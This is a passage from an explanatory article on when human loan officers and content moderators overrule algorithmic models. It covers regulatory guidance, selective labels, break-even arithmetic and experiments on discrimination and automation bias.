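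A high override rate can mean that staff are undisciplined or that the model is poor. The OCC warned that excessive overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model, but it also advised banks to check whether the model was missing something important. The model standards of the CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, focus more on faults in the model and require a bank to recalibrate or replace one that staff frequently and materially override. Individual overrides must be documented, justified and approved at the appropriate level.

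An April 2008 provision in the rulebook of Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately. A bank can track how approved low-scoring applicants repay, but not how refused high-scoring applicants would have repaid, because they never received the loan (the problem of selective labels).

Loan officers also take a greater personal risk when they approve a loan against the model's advice than when they refuse one. If the loan defaults, their name is on the file, whereas a wrongly refused applicant usually goes unnoticed. Züger and colleagues note that staff who fear serious consequences for individual mistakes may be less willing to depart from the system's recommendation. They add that an officer whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on lending volume. Requiring a reason and a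 signature only for overrides adds to the pressure to refuse when the model advises it.

### What American supervisors say now

On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the new text, does not mention overrides. On the same day the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 document, including its advice on maximum override rates, reasons and yellow bands. Banks can keep their own caps and approval rules, but the new guidance gives no standard for designing them.

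The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with enough influence to change a model should examine it critically. These experts review the model as a whole, so the principle gives no authority to a loan officer who thinks the model is wrong about one applicant.

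Fair-lending law still limits overrides. In its 1997 document, the OCC told examiners to look for cases where a bank made an exception for one applicant but refused a similar applicant from a legally protected group. That advice has been withdrawn, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act remains in force, so a bank that grants exceptions unevenly can be discriminating illegally.

The new guidance also leaves out some systems that loan officers may have to question. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. This could exempt some traffic-light systems like those in Germany, but not a statistical credit score that feeds into them. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including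 these newer systems.

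## Who gains and who loses when loan officers overrule the model?

A lender can make a mistake by lending to someone who defaults or by refusing someone who would have repaid. A default mainly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. An officer who overrules the model may correct or cause either mistake.

Because of selective labels, the lender's records reveal only the defaults.

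| Model recommends | Officer decides | Does the lender learn whether the applicant repays? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Approve | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

An officer who confirms the model's refusal of a creditworthy applicant has over-relied on the model, but the case falls in the last row and the lender's records don't reveal the mistake. An officer who confirms 100 refusals has no recorded errors, even if 60 of the applicants would have repaid. Confirming a wrong approval does show up in the records, because the borrower defaults. A lender that relies on its own records will therefore notice overreliance that loses it money but miss overreliance that denies loans to creditworthy applicants.

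Researchers can check whether a refusal was a mistake when the applicant gets a loan anyway. *Is the Crowd Wise Enough to Recognize Creditworthy Borrowers* uses a rare case of this from crowdlending, where many small investors decide together which loans to fund. The platform helped some loans go ahead that the crowd had not funded, so the researchers could see which of those refusals were mistakes. Most lenders have no such data, and studies of overrides differ in how well they make up for its absence.

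### Disagreeing at the right time

People who assess loans without a model often do worse than the model. In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (*Rise of the Machines*, 2025) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. Because the experiment compared people with the algorithm, it leaves open whether an officer who has seen the model's verdict can improve on it.

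Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested this in a field experiment. Human evaluators first decided on each loan application independently, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

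The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises the experiment and reports that, in all four combinations, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu's own summary, on the research page *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, adds that the researchers judged the decisions by both correct approvals and correct denials. Counting correct denials requires some way of establishing how rejected applicants would have repaid, so the experiment went beyond what an ordinary lender's records can show.

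The algorithm was already very accurate. Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that following it was sensible in most cases and that the gains came from evaluators correcting a fairly small set of mistakes. Some disagreement was necessary, since a person who always agrees with the algorithm adds nothing, but too much made the decisions worse. Evaluators who reached decisions differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this did not make the final decisions better. A lender therefore can't expect to benefit simply by hiring people whose methods differ from its model's.

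Contradictions within the algorithm's reasoning were a better guide. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm recommends refusing an applicant but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. Wang and colleagues found that such contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree with the algorithm and helped them do so when it was wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the contradictions reduced discrimination loss, the loss from following the machine in the wrong cases.

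However, showing the rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information about the applicant and less valuable when they had little. Perhaps an evaluator with few facts has nothing to check the rationale against, and so can mistake a sound reason for an odd one or the reverse.

The researchers varied the information and the rationale, and Lu told ASU News that the mechanism was sensitivity to inconsistency, not scepticism towards AI. The ASU News article nevertheless presents the experiment as evidence that loan officers do better when someone encourages them to evaluate AI critically. An officer who became more sceptical of every recommendation might well reject more good advice.

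Lu also says that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. If so, applicants gained, but whether the lender lost is less certain. One default can cost as much as several good loans earn, so an increase in defaults too small to be statistically significant could still use up the profit from the extra approvals.

### More information and fewer defaults

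Rich information and explanations also worked best together in an earlier experiment with a microlender. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied how much evaluators knew about applicants, whether they worked with a machine and whether it explained its recommendations. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together*, the small set of information had 12 items, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The large set added about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, mobile phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited places such as shopping centres and hospitals.

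| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | Its usual data | 12.8% |
| People alone | Large set | 10.6% |
| AI alone | Large set | 5.2% |
| People with AI and its explanations | Large set | 3.1% |

More information improved people's decisions a little and the AI's much more. People improved on the AI's results when they had both the large set of information and the explanations, but not when they had only one of the two. Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to active rethinking, in which an explanation drew evaluators' attention to an unfamiliar item and they connected it with others they had overlooked, sometimes exposing a mistake by the AI. This also narrowed a gender gap that arose partly because the AI relied on data about online gaming.

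The result is less favourable to human judgement than that of *The Power of Disagreement*, where people improved on the algorithm even without a rationale or rich information. The experiments' different measures may partly explain this. A default rate reflects bad loans that were approved but misses good applicants who were refused, whom a count of right approvals and right denials would take into account.

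A lender can lower its default rate just by refusing more people. Suppose it makes 500 loans and 50 borrowers default, a rate of 10%. If it had refused 100 of those borrowers, including 20 who defaulted, it would have had 30 defaults among 400 loans, a rate of 7.5%, but it would also have turned away 80 people who repaid. A lower default rate alone therefore doesn't show better judgement. Lu and Zhang report better prediction as well as fewer defaults, so their evaluators were probably not just being stricter.

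Officers also have to want the explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acting as loan officers for real $10,000 loans undervalued explanations, even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

### A lender that brought its officers back

Loan officers at a lending company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 until mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers to make the final decisions with the AI's advice. One reason was a new cap on interest rates, 24% for this company, which limited how far the AI could raise rates to offset a high risk. The company also wanted to lend to a broader set of small businesses, whose prospects are harder to judge from data.

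In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve an application, along with a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then decides. Officers must write down their reasons even when they agree with the AI, unlike at lenders that require reasons only for overrides.

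These officers had a lot of freedom and often overruled the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. On average, the officers also set higher credit limits than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and longer terms (25 months against 17). Borrowers who got a loan clearly did better under the officers' decisions than they would have under the AI's.

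The lender apparently gained too. Chen and colleagues calculate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan under the officers' decisions, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The officers did worse than the AI on about 43% of the loans. The profit figure for the AI is an estimate that depends heavily on its assumptions, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had followed the AI.

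#### How the profit measure works

The actual profit on a loan is the present value of everything the borrower pays, minus the amount lent. Chen and colleagues estimate the profit under the AI's recommendation by applying the AI's interest rate and assuming that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have borrowed proportionally less and repaid or defaulted in the same way. The officer's contribution is the actual profit minus the estimated profit, as a percentage of the amount lent.

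In an example from the paper, the AI recommends a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approves 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower takes 100,000, and the company earns a profit of 5,933. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the borrower is assumed to have taken half as much under the AI, or 50,000, for a profit of 3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference, 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the loan.

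But the AI's limit would have let this borrower take the full 100,000. If the borrower had done so at the AI's higher rate, the same calculation would give twice the profit, 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost the company 1,049 yuan. Chen and colleagues defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rises almost in step with the credit limit. This is reasonable evidence, but an officer who has just talked to the applicant may set a high limit because the applicant plans to borrow a lot. When the researchers instead assumed that people would borrow the same amount, up to the AI's limit, their findings on what helps or hinders officers became much weaker.

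Most of the officers' measured advantage comes from lending more. Their loans made about 8.1 yuan of profit per 100 yuan of approved credit, compared with about 9.5 for the AI's (average profit divided by average credit limit). If the company could have lent the extra money profitably to other borrowers, the officers' advantage would shrink or disappear.

The measure works particularly poorly for loans that the AI recommended refusing. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. They use the limit that the AI suggested even when it recommended refusal, and they assume that the replacement loans would have been repaid just as the actual loan was. If the actual borrower defaults, the estimate therefore includes a default under the AI's recommendation too. This leaves out the benefit of identifying risky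 borrowers, which is much of what a credit model is for.

Defaults mattered less at this company than at most lenders, because it nearly always recovered the principal. It counts a loan as in default when a payment is more than ten days late, which happened with roughly 16% of the loans in the sample. Collectors call and visit the borrower, and may contact relatives, acquaintances or business partners to put social pressure on the borrower. If that fails, the company sues, and the borrower cannot declare personal bankruptcy because China does not allow it. A loan can therefore be profitable for the lender and still leave the borrower worse off.

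#### When officers added or destroyed value

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to identify soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a data field. One officer noted that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, since finished. The officers' contribution averaged 0.2 percentage points of the amount lent. The table shows, in the same units, how much higher or lower it was in various circumstances.

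| Circumstance | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | −0.70 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 |
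| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |

The gains from soft information are consistent with the German severance payment case, in which staff knew something the system could not record, and with Costello and colleagues' finding that discretion helped most with customers about whom the model had little data. Hard data may help officers find such information. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers treated striking figures as red flags and used them to decide where to ask further questions.

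The link between notes and profit could also run the other way. An officer who raises a credit limit far above the AI's recommendation may write more to justify the increase, and the higher limit itself increases the measured profit if the borrower repays.

The result for officers and borrowers from the same province is more convincing evidence of favouritism, because the company assigned applications at random, so officers could not pick their own acquaintances. If an officer gives someone from home a lower interest rate, the borrower gains at the lender's expense.

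Chen and colleagues interpret the last two rows as algorithm aversion. They reason that the AI is better at complicated cases, such as borrowers with several loans, so an officer who still changes its recommendation probably distrusts it. One officer did tell them that people with over ten years' experience judge better than the model. But whether a borrower has other loans doesn't show the officer's attitude to the model. Asking to see a business licence again may be the kind of checking a careful officer should do, and its apparent effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for all the other circumstances.

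Incentives also seemed to matter. From July 2024, the company gave equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate of those loans when judging their performance. The penalty for shared origins then fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and mentions of family support became more valuable. But the penalties for the supposed signs of algorithm aversion grew, as did those for busy hours and for falling behind on approvals. The comparison covers two half-years and has no control group. The sample also leaves out loans with payments still to come, which probably excluded more of the later loans.

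#### The applicants who are missing

Chinese privacy law barred the company from keeping data on rejected applications, so the study covers only approved loans. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their conclusions, because officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved. The missing applicants are therefore mostly people whom both the AI and the officer rejected, and in those cases the officer did not change the outcome.

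That argument is sound for measuring how much profit officers added to the AI's decisions, but it does not help show whether they deferred too much. If the AI wrongly refused an applicant and the officer agreed, the lender lost a customer and the applicant lost a loan, but the profit measure counts neither loss.

Even the figure of 61% is weak evidence of how independent the officers were, because it leaves out the AI's refusals that they accepted. Suppose officers approved 100 loans, including 61 that the AI had recommended refusing. They overruled 87% of the AI's refusals if it recommended 70 in total, but only 10% if it recommended 610.

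### How many borrowers must repay?

Reversing a refusal can be good for the applicant and bad for the lender even when the applicant is more likely than not to repay. Suppose an officer reverses 50 refusals, and 35 of the borrowers repay while 15 default. The lender earns 10 on each good loan and loses 40 on each default:

35 × 10 − 15 × 40 = 350 − 600 = −250

The lender loses 250, although 35 people now have credit that the model would have wrongly denied them. To find the share of borrowers who must repay for the lender to break even, let *p* be that share. The expected profit per loan is zero when

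*p* × profit = (1 − *p*) × loss

which gives

*p* = loss ÷ (loss + profit) = 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%

Of the borrowers the officer approved, 70% repaid, so the lender would have done better to leave all 50 refusals in place. A model whose predictions are accurate on average, with a threshold set for profit, will refuse everyone whose chance of repaying is below 80%. It will therefore refuse a whole group with a 70% chance, even though most of them would have repaid. From their point of view, those who would have repaid were wrongly refused, but the lender made no mistake given what it knew.

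The break-even share depends on how much a default costs:

| Loss per default | Profit per good loan | Break-even share | Result of the 50 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% | +275 |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | +50 |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | −250 |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | −1,000 |

The Chinese company recovers nearly all its principal, which puts it closer to the top of the table and may help explain how its officers could reverse so many refusals without obvious losses. A cap on interest rates has the opposite effect. If it cuts the profit on a good loan from 10 to 5 while a default still costs 40, the break-even share rises from 80% to 89%, and the lender has reason to refuse more people.

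A lender can sometimes keep the good reversals and stop the bad ones. Suppose the officer had a documented reason, such as a severance payment, for 20 of the 50 reversals, and 19 of those borrowers repaid. The other 30 rested on a gut feeling, and 16 of those borrowers repaid. The documented group earned the lender 150, and the other group lost it 400. This difference is why the OCC wanted banks to track results by type of reason. Banning gut-feeling reversals would turn the lender's loss of 250 into a profit of 150, but it would also deny loans to the 16 borrowers in that group who repaid.

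The 14 who defaulted might have been better off without a loan, since a default can bring fees, a damaged credit record and debt collectors. Applicants therefore have their own break-even repayment rate. If a loan is worth 20 to a borrower who repays, and a default costs the borrower 20, lending helps applicants on average whenever more than half of them repay. When between 50% and 80% repay, lending helps them on average but loses the lender money. An officer who approves those loans helps the applicants at the employer's expense, and better training or a more accurate reading of the file would not remove that conflict.

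When officers reverse the model's refusals, the lender also learns how some people below the threshold repay. But officers choose those people for a reason, so they may repay more or less often than the rest. A lender could estimate how many wrongful refusals its officers let stand by approving a random sample of the applicants whom both the model and the officer refused. If it made 50 such loans and 70% were repaid, it would lose 250.

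## Does a human decision-maker correct a discriminatory model?

A model may wrongly refuse people from one group, such as women or immigrants, more often than others. Human review is a common safeguard against this, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly for this reason. The safeguard works only if reviewers reject discriminatory recommendations without replacing them with biased decisions of their own.

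A discriminatory model can be accurate. Suppose women repay slightly more often than men, and a model therefore refuses some borderline men. Its predictions may be right on average, and a lender that follows them may earn more, but some men who would have repaid are refused a loan partly because of how other men behaved. If the model instead underestimates how often men repay, overruling it can help both the men and the lender. A reviewer paid for good predictions has a reason to correct the underestimate, but not the discrimination of an accurate model.

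### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight as a safeguard against discrimination in a 2024 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

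The researchers first asked just over 500 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work and played a trust game to simulate borrowing. In the game, each received a loan of 100 units of an experimental currency, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that turned it into 300. They could then return anything from 0 to 300 units, and on average they returned 108.

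The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It graded men much more favourably than women and Germans somewhat more favourably than Italians. The "fair" AI was fair only in that it left out gender and nationality, which lowered the lending model's accuracy from 92% to 85%. The team had tried software designed to correct bias, but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at the same time.

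Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The display broke each grade down by characteristic, so users of the generic AI could see when it marked an applicant down for being a woman. The researchers also told these users that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. Bankers earned more if an applicant they chose had returned more money, and recruiters earned more if theirs had completed more sums.

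The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI did not favour women, but their bias towards Germans was no smaller. Those who used the generic AI favoured men, and their choices also shifted against Italians.

Yet the professionals followed the advice only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

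### How can people ignore advice and still be swayed by it?

Suppose a recruiter sees 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman, and would choose the woman in 52 of them when working alone. An AI recommends the man every time. If the recruiter defers to it in ten pairs and decides the other 90 as before, the recruiter will choose the woman in about 47. This turns a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men, even though the recruiter agrees with the AI in only about 53 pairs.

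Frequent disagreement with a biased model therefore doesn't protect applicants from it. The AI changed only a few decisions, but it moved them all in the same direction, and the other 90 didn't offset them. To remove the bias, the recruiter would have to reject the advice specifically in the pairs where gender determined the recommendation.

The shift in the experiment may not have been automation bias either. The generic AI's grades contained information about how men and women had performed, and the professionals' pay depended on choosing good performers. Some of them may have understood the warning and followed the AI anyway. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

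A trust game is only a rough substitute for lending. It measures whether people choose to return money they have, while many real borrowers default because they can't repay. The bankers also had to pick one applicant from each pair and could not ask either any questions. The benefit of following the AI may also be overstated, because the researchers had no separate data for testing their models.

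### Does advice carry more weight when it fits a stereotype?

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits an existing stereotype and disregarding it when it doesn't. It could be worse than accepting every recommendation, because a reviewer would accept the discriminatory ones and reject some of the others.

In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) on decisions about teachers, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants.

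The Joint Research Centre's evidence for selective adherence is also unclear. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own, but a banker who already prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, even without looking at its advice. Selective adherence would mean that the AI changed this banker's choices more than those of a colleague who prefers women. The results do not show this, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

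Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that advice had a much stronger effect, but saw no sign that the effect depended on stereotypes. They asked 528 online participants to pick three of five job candidates from their résumés. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. In the most biased conditions, a simulated AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the other two qualified candidates, or the reverse.

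| Type of job | Candidates the AI recommended | Fits the stereotype? | Participants who mostly picked that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status | White | Yes | 90% |
| High status | Non-white | No | 91% |
| Low status | Non-white | Yes | 86% |
| Low status | White | No | 85% |

Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. Some who later called the AI's recommendations unimportant had also changed their choices, mainly when the advice went against the stereotype. This exploratory finding is the opposite of selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it matches a stereotype.

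Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between these results and the 55% in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie, and participants had only four minutes to read everything. Because each participant picked three people, changing one pick could also turn a mostly white selection into a mostly non-white one. The European professionals compared applicants who could differ in education, income, age and interview score, which gave them other reasons to choose. A biased model may therefore have most influence over borderline applicants, whose files give the reviewer little reason to prefer one decision to another.

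### Choosing not to see the reasons

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had no choice about seeing the AI's marks for gender. Chan, whose participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans, also tested letting people choose whether to see an explanation.

In the experiment registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), an AI had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could accept its recommendation and approve one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people online. Half would get a fixed bonus of $0.50, and half would get a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

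When an explanation showed that the borrower's race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Chan reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Roughly three-quarters still did not override the AI after seeing the explanation. The effect remained when Chan accounted for how well participants expected the AI's predictions to turn out, so those who overrode the AI seem to have objected to its use of race and gender without necessarily thinking its prediction was wrong.

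In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to choose to see the scores, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic ones.

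Some participants chose not to find out whether race and gender played a part in the AI's recommendation, which Chan calls wilful ignorance. A participant who doesn't know why the AI prefers one borrower can follow it and collect the bonus without feeling responsible for discrimination. When other participants could reduce the bonuses of people who had followed a biased recommendation, they imposed 51% higher penalties on those who had chosen not to know.

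These online participants had a dollar at stake. A loan officer whose salary depends on repayment has a stronger motive to ignore the model's discrimination, but also more to lose if an auditor later questions the decision.

### Reviewers bring their own biases

Even a reviewer who is willing to override the model will reduce discrimination only if their own decisions are fairer than the model's. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the biases of human evaluators at a microlender. They distinguished preference-based bias, which is liking or disliking a group regardless of its members' credit risk, from belief-based bias, which comes from beliefs about how creditworthy the group is.

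Both biases favoured women. Women at this lender did generally repay better than men, but the evaluators favoured them more than the difference justified. Belief-based bias faded as evaluators saw how individual borrowers repaid, but preference-based bias persisted. In simulations, removing either bias increased the lender's profits because more men who would repay got loans. Greater fairness therefore came with higher profits, unlike in Chan's experiment.

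An earlier version of the research, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), gives detailed figures from 311,200 applications to an Asian lender that used no AI at the time. For one month the lender approved everyone, which solved the problem of selective labels by showing who repaid among the people it would normally have refused. The researchers could then compare the shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men who would normally get a loan.

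They also trained a model on the repayment records of borrowers the evaluators had approved, then did the same with simulated evaluators who lacked one or both biases. The table shows the approval rate for creditworthy women minus the rate for creditworthy men, in percentage points.

| Evaluators' biases | Gap in evaluators' decisions | Gap in the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 9.7 | 7.5 |
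| Preference-based bias removed | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Belief-based bias removed | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Both removed | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The model inherited some of the evaluators' bias, but its gap was smaller than theirs. It learned from repayments rather than from their verdicts, so they influenced it mainly by deciding whose repayments were in its data. If they approved only the most promising men, for example, the men in the data would have looked unusually reliable, which may have offset part of the bias. The model still had a gap of 5.6 points when trained on data from unbiased simulated evaluators, so removing bias from past human decisions would not have been enough to make it treat men and women equally.

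Hu and colleagues suggest having people with reduced bias assess new applicants and a model assess returning ones. This depends on removing the evaluators' bias, which the researchers did only in a simulation. Without their biases, the evaluators would have had a gap of 2.0 points for new applicants, against 4.0 for the model. The real evaluators' gap was 12.3 points, compared with 6.9 for the model trained on their loans. If this lender had adopted the model and let the same evaluators overrule it freely, they would probably have made the decisions less fair to men.

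People can be less biased than a model. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone, and lists involving more human deliberation were fairer still. But recruiters searching by hand start without a recommendation, so this comparison does not show how well they would correct a biased list from the AI.

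### What can a reviewer see in a single file?

A reviewer can correct an unfair refusal when the file contains the evidence, such as a severance payment that the model ignored or an explanation that lists gender as a reason. Most discrimination is harder to spot. A model that never receives an applicant's gender can still rely on details that differ between men and women, such as income or gaps in employment. The explanation will then list an ordinary financial reason, which the reviewer may well find sensible.

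Discrimination may also be visible only across many decisions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and all of them would repay. The model approves 800 of the men and 700 of the women. Approving 100 more women would close the gap, but nothing in the 300 refused women's files shows which 100 a fair model would have approved. If reviewers reversed a third of all refusals without regard to gender, they would approve about 67 more men and 100 more women, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to about 7. In practice, they would also approve some applicants who later defaulted.

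Reviewers could close the gap completely by reversing only women's refusals, but they would then treat similar applicants differently because of gender. They would also need to know the gap existed, and someone who handles a few dozen files a week is unlikely to notice it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends continuously monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, as well as having individuals check them.

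A lender can easily compare approval rates for men and women, but a difference might reflect different rates of repayment. Because of selective labels, the lender's own records usually can't show whether equally creditworthy men and women have the same chance of getting a loan.

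## Do content moderators accept the classifier's verdict?

Content moderators work much faster than loan officers, often deciding in under 20 seconds. Researchers have rarely tested how knowing that a post is flagged affects professional moderators' verdicts. In the most direct experiment, professional moderators were as accurate with partly wrong machine explanations as without any. Crowd workers and ordinary users were easier to mislead, but some of them had harder tasks.

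### What the moderator sees

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, ran that experiment with 25 Snapchat moderators. In one version, moderators saw a post, a notice that someone had reported it as potentially harmful, and the wording of the rule it supposedly broke. They then chose between "violation" and "no violation". A second version replaced the rule with highlights that labelled parts of the post, for example as the target of an attack or a dehumanising comparison. A third showed the post without an explanation. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post in that version, though individual averages ranged from under seven seconds to 45.

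Time pressure also limits what platforms learn from these decisions. Facebook's reviewers typically don't record why they clear a post, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork*. Meta, which owns Facebook, says recording reasons would take time, so people could review fewer posts.

A quality score can discourage overrides. If a platform counts a decision as correct when it matches an earlier one, a moderator who rejects a wrong flag that a colleague accepted will lose points despite being right. Language models could add to this pressure. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that pick out the relevant policy clauses for a moderator, and others that check a moderator's written decision for vague reasoning or misunderstandings. If the checking model makes the same mistakes as the classifier, a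 moderator who rejects a wrong flag will have to disagree with both.

Reading abuse all day also harms moderators' mental health, so *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes modifying hate speech before they read it. But moderators who saw only the modified text would depend on software both to flag a post and to supply the evidence for judging it.

### Which errors can reach a person?

A moderator can override the classifier only on posts that reach the review queue. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst describes how a platform might enforce a ban on nudity. It could send every flagged image to a person, or automatically block images that the software classifies as nudity with more than 95% confidence. It could also require more than 80% confidence that the picture contains no baby, to avoid blocking breastfeeding photos. With automatic blocking, a moderator sees a wrongly blocked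 image only if the user appeals.

Thresholds also leave many harmful posts unreviewed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets in several languages by a hate score and found that about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%. If a million tweets included 1,000 hateful ones, moderators would read 32,000 tweets to find about 500 hateful ones, which would take 160 hours at 18 seconds per tweet. Finding the rest would mean reading the other 968,000 tweets, which would take another 4,840 hours.

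Moderators have to reject many flags even near the top of the ranking. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets were offensive but not hateful, for example because they contained profanity without targeting a protected group. The number of moderators needed varied greatly by language. About 1,000 moderators reading the highest-ranked tweets first could prevent much of the exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

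Platforms can change their thresholds quickly. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts. The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes* reports that this made the software less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove harmless ones.

More recently, Meta has also used language models to take posts out of the review queue when the company is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. This gives moderators more time for doubtful posts, but nobody checks a post that the model wrongly clears unless someone complains.

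Complaints have also become more important because Meta now relies more on user reports than on its own detection for many kinds of violation, including hateful conduct, according to *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. But a report does not guarantee that a person will review the post. Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes a Holocaust-denial post that users reported six times. In four instances, Meta's systems either found no violation or closed the case automatically.

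### Professionals who saw wrong explanations

Each of the Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each version. Of these posts, 90% broke the rules. In the two versions with explanations, 80% of posts broke the rules and had a correct explanation, 10% broke the rules but had a wrong explanation, and 10% broke no rule but had an explanation indicating that they did.

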